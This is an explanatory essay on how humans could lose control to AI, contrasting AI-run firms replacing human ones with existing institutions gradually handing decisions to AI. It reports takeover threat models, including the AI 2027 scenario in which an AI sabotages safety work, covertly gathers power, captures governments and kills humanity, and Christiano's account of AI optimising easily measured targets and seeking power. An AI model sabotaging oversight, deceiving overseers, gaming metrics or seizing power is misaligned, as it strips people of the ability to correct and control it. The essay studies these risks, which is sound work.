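# Replacement and incremental modification: two routes by which humans could lose control to AI

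## What the two routes are and how to tell them apart

People get most large things done through organisations such as firms, banks, courts and ministries, which until now people have both run and staffed. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes on more of the work, people could lose control of what these organisations do. This could happen by two routes. In replacement, a new AI-run system takes over a function from outside, and the human organisation that used to perform it shrinks or closes. In incremental modification, the existing organisation keeps its name and legal powers while its work and decisions pass step by step to AI.

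Suppose a bank lends to small businesses, and a new lender opens with no loan officers. The new lender's software reads an applicant's accounts, sets the interest rate, pays out the money and chases late payments. It answers within a minute and charges less than the bank. Borrowers move to it, the bank's loan book shrinks, and after some years the bank closes its lending department. The bank's managers decided every loan it made until the last day, but they had fewer and fewer loans to decide.

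Now suppose no such rival appears. The bank buys a program that scores applicants, and its loan officers treat the score as advice. They find it is usually right and stop questioning it. Management lets the program approve small loans by itself, then larger ones, and later lets it set the cut-off score, the interest rates and the sums available for each region. The directors still sign the lending policy every year, though none of them could say what would happen if they changed it. The bank keeps its name and licence, and it may be lending more than ever.

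A case resembling the early steps of this second story has already reached the European Union's highest court, the CJEU. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether a person will repay. When a loan applicant challenged it, SCHUFA replied that the bank was ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting her, according to the law firm TLT's note *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. The court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating the score was itself an automated decision wherever a lender draws strongly on it. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on a finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The bank kept the right to decide, but the score largely determined the outcome. People at SCHUFA still designed the score, however, so control had moved from the bank's staff towards SCHUFA's and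 remained with humans.

### What it means to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that writers on the subject seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that would not come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. Whoever sets the goals is an "entity", which may be a person, a board or a nation. Whatever the entity uses to reach them is a "system". On this account control has four requirements:

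- The entity can set goals, and can reset them when its wishes or circumstances change.
- The system has a working control loop: it senses its surroundings, decides, intervenes, and senses again.
- The system has enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety.
- Any smaller units inside the system, such as departments or employees, have aims that fit the larger goal well enough.

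A bank's board that wants to lend more to farmers must be able to adopt that goal, see whether farmers are getting loans, keep lending through a bad harvest, and trust the lending department not to lend to easier customers instead.

Chin and colleagues also express the idea as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" when system *s* can reliably achieve goal *g*. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some *s* available for which the function returns "yes". Under replacement, the directors can still choose *g*, but their *s*, the bank, no longer reaches the borrowers. Under modification, *s* may work better than before, but the directors have less control over which *g* it pursues. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do, and count only the capacity it exercises towards control. A credit committee's power to overrule the program therefore doesn't count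 if the committee never uses it.

Control in this sense always belongs to someone, at some level. A delivery company and its drivers are each in control of their own goals, though the company does not steer the trucks and the drivers do not set its strategy. Delegating low-level decisions is thus an ordinary part of running anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise holds that delegation alone does not disempower people, who may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Disempowerment is the far end of the scale, where people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025).

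Humans can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges lose control over whether cases are decided well but no AI system gains that control.

### Formal and effective authority

Modification is hard to see from outside because the legal right to decide stays where it was. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and models how different people can come to hold each.

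In the model a principal holds the right to choose a project, and an agent looks for projects and recommends one. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, at a cost *g*<sub>P</sub>(*E*) that climbs steeply with effort. The agent finds out with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice could be much worse, and she can expect a fraction *α* of *B* from it. Her expected payoff is

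*u*<sub>P</sub> = *E B* + (1 − *E*) *e α B* − *g*<sub>P</sub>(*E*).

The agent effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the principal understands a case and *e* is the probability that the agent does. With invented numbers, if the principal understands 5% of cases and the agent understands 95%, the agent's choice prevails about 90% of the time without any change in the rules.

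The formula also shows why a sensible principal might let this happen. She gains from further checking until its marginal cost reaches *B*(1 − *eα*). That quantity falls as the agent becomes better informed (*e* rises) or its aims get closer to hers (*α* rises). She therefore has less reason to check a better agent, and can lose effective authority without anyone being lazy or deceived. Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that have the same effect, including overload and urgency. A program that produces thousands of recommendations a day, each needing an immediate answer, creates both.

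But their agents are people with private interests, and the model leaves open who benefits when the agent is software. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) builds on the sociologist Max Weber's point that a right to command does not guarantee obedience. It argues that AI agents, unlike human staff, do not tend by themselves to separate formal authority from actual power, and that this separation comes instead from whoever designs and configures them. On that view, the directors of the modified bank may have lost control to a software supplier's engineers. That would be serious for the bank, but less serious for humanity than losing control to the software itself.

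### One test, and two distinctions it does not follow

The two routes differ in whether the organisation that held a function still holds it. If a bank still makes the loans in name and law, its lending has been modified, even if its staff do little or none of the work. If the bank has stopped lending and something else makes the loans, the new lender has replaced it, even if the bank still sells insurance.

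Whether a change counts as replacement or modification depends on which organisation one considers. When a new lender drives an old bank out of business, the bank is replaced, but the country's banking system, with its central bank and laws, remains and has only changed its members. Replacing firms can therefore modify the larger institution that contains them. Neither route is in itself a loss of human control, since people may own and direct the new lender, and the old bank's directors may fully understand their program.

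Speed and intent don't reliably distinguish replacement from modification. The Chilean military's overthrow of Salvador Allende's elected government on 11 September 1973 was a fast, deliberate replacement, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses it as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. But replacement can also be slow. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* describes how market institutions in China and Cuba grew up in competition with state-controlled ones and could erode them as more people defected. The people who defect need not intend the final result, just as the new lender in the example wants customers and need not wish the bank any harm.

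Modification varies as much. Mahoney and Thelen trace how British governments deliberately remade the House of Lords over a century, cutting its powers in 1911, adding life peers in 1958 and removing most hereditary peers around 2000. The automation of American share trading also took years, but no one planned the outcome. Chin recounts how, on 6 May 2010, one large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, and almost $1 trillion of market value disappeared and mostly returned within half an hour. The exchanges survived, and although the modification was slow, its worst consequence took minutes. Modification could also be as fast as a coup if a bank's board handed every loan approval to AI at a single meeting.

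### Four modes of institutional change

Mahoney and Thelen sort changes into finer categories, based on what happens to an institution's rules. They take these categories from earlier work by Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen.

Displacement removes the old rules and brings in new ones, as with the markets in China and Cuba. Layering adds new rules on top of or beside the old. European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones, in the hope of shifting the balance later. In drift, the rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world around them does. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the cities as the population moved there. Conversion also leaves the rules formally intact, but people put them to a new use, as when the YMCA's leaders turned a mainly religious body into a broad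 community organisation.

Drift and conversion are both forms of incremental modification. In drift, a rule stays the same while circumstances change, as when a bank still requires an officer to review every loan application after applications rise from twenty a day to five thousand. In conversion, an institution puts something it already has to a new use, as when the bank starts letting a scoring program it bought for advice decide who gets a loan.

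Displacement corresponds to replacement when the new rules come with a new organisation. The match is imperfect because Mahoney and Thelen classify rules, while the test above concerns organisations. A bank that replaces its credit manual with a program has displaced its rules, but the bank survives. Layering can turn into either route. A bank that opens an automated lending arm beside its human one has modified itself, but if the arm becomes a separate company and takes the customers, it has replaced the old department. Mahoney and Thelen see the same possibility in school vouchers, which begin as an addition to neighbourhood schools and may end up undermining them.

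They also say that the mode to expect depends on whether defenders of the old arrangement can veto change and how much discretion its rules leave to the people who apply them.

| | Rules leave little discretion | Rules leave much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have a strong veto | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders have a weak veto | Displacement | Conversion |

If this carries over to AI, a well-defended organisation such as a government department is more likely to change from within than to disappear. But a veto over one institution gives no power over another. A bank's employees might stop their managers from installing the program, but they would have no say in whether the new lender opens.

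### How other writers divide the subject

Most writers on AI risk divide the subject by speed, and few distinguish replacement from modification. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or unrecoverable decline, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes irreversible collapse. Both routes can contribute to accumulative risk, since an economy may become fragile whether its banks close or are hollowed out. But neither route has to end in collapse, since people could lose control of lending while credit continues to flow smoothly.

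*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three outcomes, any of which could result from either route. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build decent lives, for instance by getting food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Bales also warns against assuming that humans lose power whenever AI gains it. The total capacity to do things can grow, so a researcher who cures cancer gains power while also giving others more. Similarly, a new AI lender that serves people whom no bank would serve has so far taken nothing from anyone.

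The phrase "gradual disempowerment" covers some of both routes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need them. They expect managers inside existing firms to cede decisions to AI, which is modification, and those who resist to be "displaced by those who do not", which is replacement. Later writers use the phrase for one route or the other. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses gradual disempowerment as an objection to letting AI systems operate through corporations of their own, which is a worry about replacement. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses it for modification, in which institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and optimise it away. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out organised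 resistance and social conflict, either of which could slow or reverse the process. The objection applies to both routes, though people resisting replacement may have to do so from an organisation that is already shrinking, while those resisting modification can work inside the one being changed.

The routes can also follow one another. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of humans and AI, and only later with autonomous agents. In the bank's case, lenders that have modified themselves would take business from those that have not. Displacement within firms would thus lead some firms to displace others before any lender without people enters the market.

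## How new AI-run organisations could displace human ones

Writers describe two versions of replacement. In the market version, firms without people win customers from firms that employ people, until production no longer needs human workers or even human customers. In the seizure version, AI systems with their own goals take power directly.

The market version depends on AI-only firms, in which AI does all the work and management, regardless of who owns them. Founders build an AI-native firm around AI, but people usually still own and staff it. The lender with no loan officers would be AI-native if a few founders still ran it, but AI-only if they had handed its management to software too.

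### The market version

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander begins *Ascended Economy?* (2016) with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football practice. The company could raise its profits by replacing the inventor with an algorithm, then the workers with robots, then the chief executive with software. An automated investment fund could buy the shares, and the batteries could go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies, which would sell to one another. The economy would still grow, but the growth might no longer benefit anyone.

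Much of Alexander's story describes modification, since the same company keeps making the batteries. But he also imagines a new organisation, an automated ride-hailing service written by a programmer. The service takes payment in cryptocurrency and offers a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the service it would also have to arrest every driver and passenger.

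He also asked whether such firms could do without human customers. Suppose one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. The two could trade and expand indefinitely without anyone wanting steel or robots. Alexander thought a loop like this would probably form only by accident, because the first firms would have to sell to people and later firms to those firms. He did not expect an ascended economy, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

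*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes what might push an economy in this direction. His story starts with software that recommends business decisions, which managers use to automate most of their own jobs. Companies that adopt it close deals faster, and the rest fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls the result a "production web", a network of companies that can operate without outside input. Within a few years, software and robots replace the staff of most of these companies. The companies also stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the payment records they would need to track the companies' activity.

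People have little reason to object at first, because the companies sell them goods very cheaply. The low prices also make it hard to win a case against the companies, since competition law mainly covers harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, the companies' sites are well defended and supply many of people's basic needs.

Critch tells the story three times with different details. In the second telling, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in the third, some banks survive by automating themselves. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever firm produces more. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues even if participants drop out or swap roles. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who is in front. If he is right, a regulator could not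 keep people in control of lending just by keeping the new lender out of the market, because the old bank might automate itself under the same pressure.

Neither Alexander nor Critch explains in much detail why a firm without people would compete so much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers reasons in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), though he is only "25% sure" that his account is roughly right. A growing firm today has to find and train people, but an AI-only firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, for the price of the computing power. Because the cost of training would be spread over thousands of copies, the firm could afford to give each one much deeper expertise than a human employee has time to acquire. The copies could also send what they learned to a central model, which would manage the firm with full information, whereas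 a human chief executive relies on filtered reports.

Patel takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, who cannot be copied. But an AI-only lender that did well in Poland could open in Peru with the same staff and habits. Patel expects such firms to grow much larger than today's because their internal work would be so easy to coordinate. He doubts that one firm would necessarily absorb the whole economy, since a firm's internal plans can become unrealistic unless it keeps correcting them in response to profits and losses.

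### The seizure version

In the market version, AI systems may do only what their firms ask of them. The seizure version also assumes that some systems will try to gain power. Bales sets out the usual argument for this assumption. Some AI systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, and money, computing power and technology help with almost any goal, so many such systems would try to acquire them. They might not stop at a modest amount, because more is usually more useful. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise deny that every capable AI must seek power. They add that capability matters in combination with autonomy, access to outside systems and the ability to keep operating over time.

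*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI seizure of power in unusual detail. The scenario, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety work. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real aim is to gather power for Agent-4.

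At the end of 2027 Agent-5 might be able to launch a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. It makes itself useful to officials instead, and they come to rely on its advice. During 2028 the United States and China both open special economic zones in which AI plans production and governments waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere come to build factories, following instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and glasses. The zones use most of their new capacity to build more, and by the end of the year they produce a million robots a month.

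In 2029 the American and Chinese systems negotiate a shared successor, and the two governments mistake the deal for a peace agreement. Zones spread around the world. Most people either go through the motions of their jobs or live on a generous basic income. In mid-2030 the new system runs out of room and kills nearly all humans with biological weapons because they are in its way.

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous, while today's human economy takes around twenty years. At those rates, a robot economy that began at 1% of the size of the human one would overtake it in about seven years. The scenario moves faster because the zones also trade with the human economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues support their estimate by noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory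 relies on mines, steelworks and chip plants that it does not build, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could copy itself.

Kokotajlo and colleagues place people's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the first zone opens. At that point OpenBrain's leaders and many officials still hold their posts, but Agent-5 shapes their decisions. The scenario therefore begins with incremental modification of a company and a government, through which the AI gets permission to build a separate economy. That economy later frees the AI from needing people. Governments have their own reasons to give permission. Rodriguez reports from an interview with Kokotajlo that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain enormous economic and military advantages.

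The authors have revised their dates several times. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved that median to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, although China had not centralised its AI companies as the scenario predicted.

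Then, in November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. These revisions support the scenario's first half more than its second, because they concern AI research, while robot factories also depend on construction, raw materials and government permission.

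In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts the race ending. He argues that a world able to build nanobots by 2030 could also sequence viruses in real time, and would probably detect a quietly spreading biological weapon. This makes extinction less likely if people still control the sequencing systems. In the scenario they do not, because by 2030 the same AI has captured the governments that would have to respond to an alarm.

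### What a self-sufficient AI economy would need

An AI-only firm could drive a human competitor out of business while still buying its electricity from a power company staffed by people. An economy of such firms would be self-sufficient only if it could meet all its needs without people. None of the scenarios lists all of these needs, but together they cover most of them.

| Need | How the scenarios meet it | Who supplies it today |
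|---|---|---|
| Energy | Automated utilities join the production web (Critch) | Power companies, grid operators and fuel suppliers with human staff |
| Chips | Computing power replaces hiring as the main limit on growth (Patel) | A few human-run manufacturers, with the most advanced plants mainly in Taiwan |
| Physical labour | People build the first factories, then robots take over (*AI 2027*) | Builders, miners, electricians, drivers and repair crews, with robots for some tasks |
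| Legal standing | Automated companies keep human boards (Critch) | People who register companies, serve as directors and answer for contracts |
| Payments | Companies adopt digital currencies or use automated banks (Critch) | Banks, card networks and issuers of digital money, all under human ownership |
| Protection | Companies defend their own sites (Critch) and AI runs the weapons (*AI 2027*) | Police, courts and armies |

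People still supply something essential in every row of the table. Physical labour may be among the last of these needs that AI can meet for itself. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, companies without human managers spread during the 2030s, but people keep many physical jobs until cheap general-purpose robots arrive late in the decade. Better technology won't provide legal standing, which depends on what lawmakers allow. Until lawmakers recognise AI systems as legal persons, an AI-only firm needs someone to own it or sign for it, though one willing person may be enough.

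People who supply what AI-run organisations need have power over them only if they are willing to stop supplying it. A power company has no commercial reason to turn away a customer that pays its bills, and the builders in *AI 2027* come to the zones because the pay is extraordinary. They do all the early physical work but have no say in it. A government could refuse on everyone's behalf by denying permits or grid connections. But in Critch's third telling, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to follow or fall behind. For a refusal to work, enough countries would have to take part that the companies could not move elsewhere.

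### The objection that organisations change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Their argument allows for rapid progress in methods, because adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. To adopt a new tool, a hospital or bank has to reorganise its work, learn where the tool fails and satisfy its regulators.

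New firms, however, need not wait for old ones to adopt AI. The bank in the earlier example would have to retrain its loan officers and connect the scoring program to decades of old records. The new lender avoids both tasks because it has no loan officers or old records. If Patel is right about copying, it also avoids the years that a young firm usually spends hiring. The slower existing organisations are to change, the longer an entrant has to take their customers, so slow adoption could make replacement more likely than modification.

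This reply works better in some industries than in others. The new lender still needs a licence, money to lend and borrowers who trust it. It also lacks the bank's records of which customers repaid their debts. Patel himself expects this kind of private knowledge to become more valuable once anyone can copy skilled workers. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, he notes, but it would still lack the driving data behind Tesla's self-driving software. Other delays come from outside the firm. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superintelligence advises the government, but new medicines still pass through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed. The factories go up quickly only because governments waive the rules for them.

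Replacement should therefore come sooner in online services, where an entrant needs few permits and little equipment, than in hospitals or power stations. Trials of AI-run businesses provide some early evidence of how well AI-only entrants would perform.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that businesses have good reason to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled systems make too many expensive mistakes. This is persuasive where the firm pays for the mistakes. A lender whose software approves loans that won't be repaid will lose money and fix the software. But if the software makes money for the lender by steering borrowers into debts that ruin them, the lender has much less reason to interfere. Alexander makes the more general point that automated companies would have no scruples except those that people had managed to program into them.

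### The objection that people would still own the firms

Even if AI-only firms produced everything, someone would own them. Alexander describes people as the "stockholders of last resort". A firm may belong to a fund that belongs to another fund, but people put up the first money, so the chain should end with people. A rich donor might endow an automated charity to support mathematics, which could then keep spending on it even if no living person shared the donor's preference. But a charity with 0.1% of the world's money would direct only about 0.1% of the economy.

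Competition alone does not seem to end the owners' control of automated firms. An automated firm can match its rivals' speed and investment and still pay its shareholders, or change course when they ask. As long as its AI managers work for the owners, the owners can decide what the production is for. On this view, market competition leads to a loss of control only if the managers' aims differ from the owners', which would make the alignment of AI systems the main problem.

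Owners would need some way to tell whether the managers were working for them. Patel argues that inside an AI-only firm, the usual problem of employees pursuing their own interests disappears, because every worker can be a copy with the same aims. The problem gets worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI managers know everything about the business and the shareholders know as little as they do now. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the shareholders keep formal authority while real authority goes to the managers, who are nearly always better informed. Competition can widen the gap. A board that reviews each large decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so each board may give up its reviews while wishing that the others had kept theirs. At the end of Critch's story, the boards still exist, but their members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people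 or merely keeping them content.

Errors could also build up along long chains of ownership and supply. Alexander suggests that if each firm gets what the next one wants slightly wrong, a firm a hundred steps from any human could be doing something no one wants. As a rough illustration, if each step preserved 99% of the original purpose, about 37% would be left after a hundred steps. In practice, errors might partly cancel out, and owners could correct some of the ones they noticed. But every firm in the chain might be reporting healthy profits, which would make the errors harder to notice.

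Alexander also points out that telling a company to maximise shareholder value is different from telling it to do what shareholders want. A company that took the first instruction literally might destroy a forest its shareholders would rather keep. Under the definition of control proposed by Chin and colleagues, shareholders who receive dividends but cannot change the company's goals do not control it.

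The deepest disagreement is over what gives owners control. Alexander's 0.1% calculation assumes that money will still determine who directs the economy, which requires courts and police that will enforce a shareholder's rights against a company. If those institutions still answer to people, shareholders can sell their stakes, sue or replace the management. In *AI 2027*, the institutions no longer answer to people. By late 2029 the early investors in the zones are trillionaires, but their wealth does not protect them the following year.

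Even where share ownership lets some people control firms, it also leaves out most people. Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares loses bargaining power when firms stop needing workers. Alexander hopes that governments or charities would give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. That would provide an income, but citizens with only a few shares each would have to vote together to influence any company, and its managers would still know far more about it than they did.

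## How existing institutions could stop answering to people

People could also lose control without any new organisation opening. Today's companies, broadcasters and ministries could carry on under their own names and gradually stop doing what people want. Kulveit and colleagues set out in detail how this might happen. They don't assume that any AI system seeks power, or that AI improves in a sudden leap. Their argument has six steps:

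1. Large systems such as the economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
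4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all go wrong together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

### What keeps the economy and culture serving people

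In the United States, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues sourced in 2024, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. They describe the labour share as stable for over a century. People therefore do most of the buying, and most can afford to because someone pays them to work. A customer can get a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, whether or not they care about the customer.

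People steer the economy explicitly when they boycott a company, go on strike or refuse to work in an industry they think is harmful. But Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, purchases or consent, matters more. For example, a company loses customers if it makes something nobody wants, and loses staff if it treats them badly enough. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A cigarette maker that struggles to recruit good chemists could use AI instead, and strikers have less leverage if AI can do their jobs. If AI reduces what people earn, they will also have less to spend, which gives firms less reason to make what they want.

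Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, which for them includes beliefs and habits as well as art and media. People shape culture explicitly when they teach, criticise or moderate what others publish. They also limit it implicitly, because ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. Harmful ideologies have spread widely, but those that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear too.

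AI could loosen this limit because software can now write, recommend and respond to ideas. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1, fall into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They consider the harm small. The case is also an imperfect example of machine culture, since people did most of the early spreading.

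The last step of the argument allows for two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. If output grew tenfold while the share that people direct fell from 100% to 20%, they would direct twice as much as before, but four-fifths of production would serve other ends. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities have little influence in the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or firms might stop maintaining supply chains that only people use.

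The AI researcher Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that all of humanity would lose power in this way. Like Alexander, he expects people to keep owning the capital. Even if AI systems earned wages of their own, anyone could cheaply make more copies of them, which would push those wages down, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence, but expects a few to become extremely powerful. He can imagine everyone losing power even after developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

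These few people would have the same problem as the shareholders of an AI-only firm, who may be unable to tell whether its managers are working for them. This problem can arise even in a company that still has human staff.

### One firm, step by step

Suppose an insurer employs 200 people to settle claims for damaged homes. It buys software that reads the policy, the customer's photographs and the builder's quote.

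At first the software only suggests a payment, and a claims handler decides what to pay and writes down why. She no longer forms her own first impression, because it is hard to look at a stained ceiling and ignore the figure already on the screen. But she and her 199 colleagues practise this judgement every day and can still tell when the figure is wrong.

The company then lets each payment the software suggests go out after a day unless someone objects. A handler who objects has to write an explanation and falls behind on her daily target. The handlers can still overrule the software, but they no longer make a decision about every claim.

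Around this time the insurer also rearranges its work to suit the software. Customers must choose the type of damage from a fixed list, and the company closes the telephone line on which they used to explain what had happened. The software makes fewer mistakes as a result, but the handlers no longer hear about anything that does not fit the form. Waymo similarly started its driverless taxis in marked-off parts of suburban Phoenix, with new roads and predictable sunshine, as Skorburg (2026) recounts in *Will AI Harm Us?*. He expects most ways of making AI reliable to involve rebuilding human work around it, and this worries him more than an AI rebellion does.

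Next, the software settles ordinary claims by itself and passes only the 3% it classes as unusual to the 20 handlers the company keeps to review them. If the software underpays every claim for a burst pipe by a tenth, none of those claims looks unusual, so none reaches a person. People no longer see ordinary claims, and the software's own settings determine which of its errors they can find. The company also stops hiring trainees, who used to learn the job on ordinary claims.

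Finally, the claims director signs a quarterly statement the software drafted. She could legally refuse, but nobody on her staff could settle the claims by hand or work out better settings, so refusing would mean stopping payments to thousands of people with leaking roofs. The board could announce a more generous policy for flood victims, but it would depend on the software to carry out the policy and to report whether it had done so. The company's leaders have lost the ability to change its goals and check the results, which is central to Chin and colleagues' definition of control.

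Nobody at the insurer decided to give up control. Each change saved money, and customers may have received their payments sooner. Davidson would not necessarily object even to the last change, because he argues that it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions away from AI that is more competent and better motivated than people. But the claims director cannot independently check whether her software fits that description.

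### Institutions that pursue what they can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect the software's aims to differ from what customers need. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob has no similar way to test whether electing her would help create the society he wants. Machine learning lets institutions try vastly more strategies, so their ability to reach measurable goals improves much faster than their ability to reach other goals.

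The insurer, for example, can measure its costs and the number of complaints. Software could reduce complaints by paying claims fairly, or by learning which customers give up after a second request for documents and sending them that request. Both methods would look like an improvement in the monthly figures.

Christiano expects similar problems across society. A police force that aims for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security could end up hiding its failures. Investors could own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers tricked them into believing that their money was changing the world. Legislators could get better at seeming to solve problems and make it harder for voters to see the ones that remained. Christiano thinks people would notice some of this and choose better measures, which would work for a while. Eventually the systems would become too complex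 for people to correct by reasoning alone, so people would use machine learning to make the corrections too, and it would again optimize for something easy to measure.

He doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer, and the early signs would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

Companies already chase misleading targets without AI, and Christiano claims that AI will make this old problem much worse. He offers examples and reasoning but no measurements. AI could also make some neglected things easier to measure. For example, the insurer could have software interview every customer six months after a claim, which would once have cost too much. Davidson expects that leaders who want truthful AI advisers will be able to get them if developers solve alignment. Such advisers would help the claims director if she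 wanted to know about the customers who gave up, but they would help less if the company profited from not knowing.

The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek power for themselves. In one version, existing institutions stay in place, but as armies and government offices become more automated, leaders might one day discover that they no longer control these institutions. Christiano imagines military commanders issuing an order and finding that nothing happens. The claims director's position is less extreme, since her software would still follow new instructions if anyone knew which ones to give.

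### Why firms keep automating when restraint would pay

Competition could keep a board from limiting the software to advice, even if the board sees these problems coming. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how competition can push firms into automating more than is good for them, even when they all foresee the result. The paper studies lost jobs and sales, and does not address control.

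The basic model has one industry with *N* identical firms. Each firm decides once, at the same time as the others, what share of its tasks to automate. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's products, while owners spend theirs elsewhere. Workers who lose their jobs recover only part of their lost income from new work or benefits. Wages stay fixed, and every firm understands how layoffs reduce sales.

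A firm that automates a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*, where *w* is the wage and *c* is the cost of using AI. The industry loses sales of

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*,

where *λ* is the fraction of income that workers spend on its products and *η* is the fraction of lost income that they recover. Because the firms share the market equally, the firm that automates bears only *ℓ*/*N* of this loss. Its rivals bear the rest. Economists call such a cost to others an externality.

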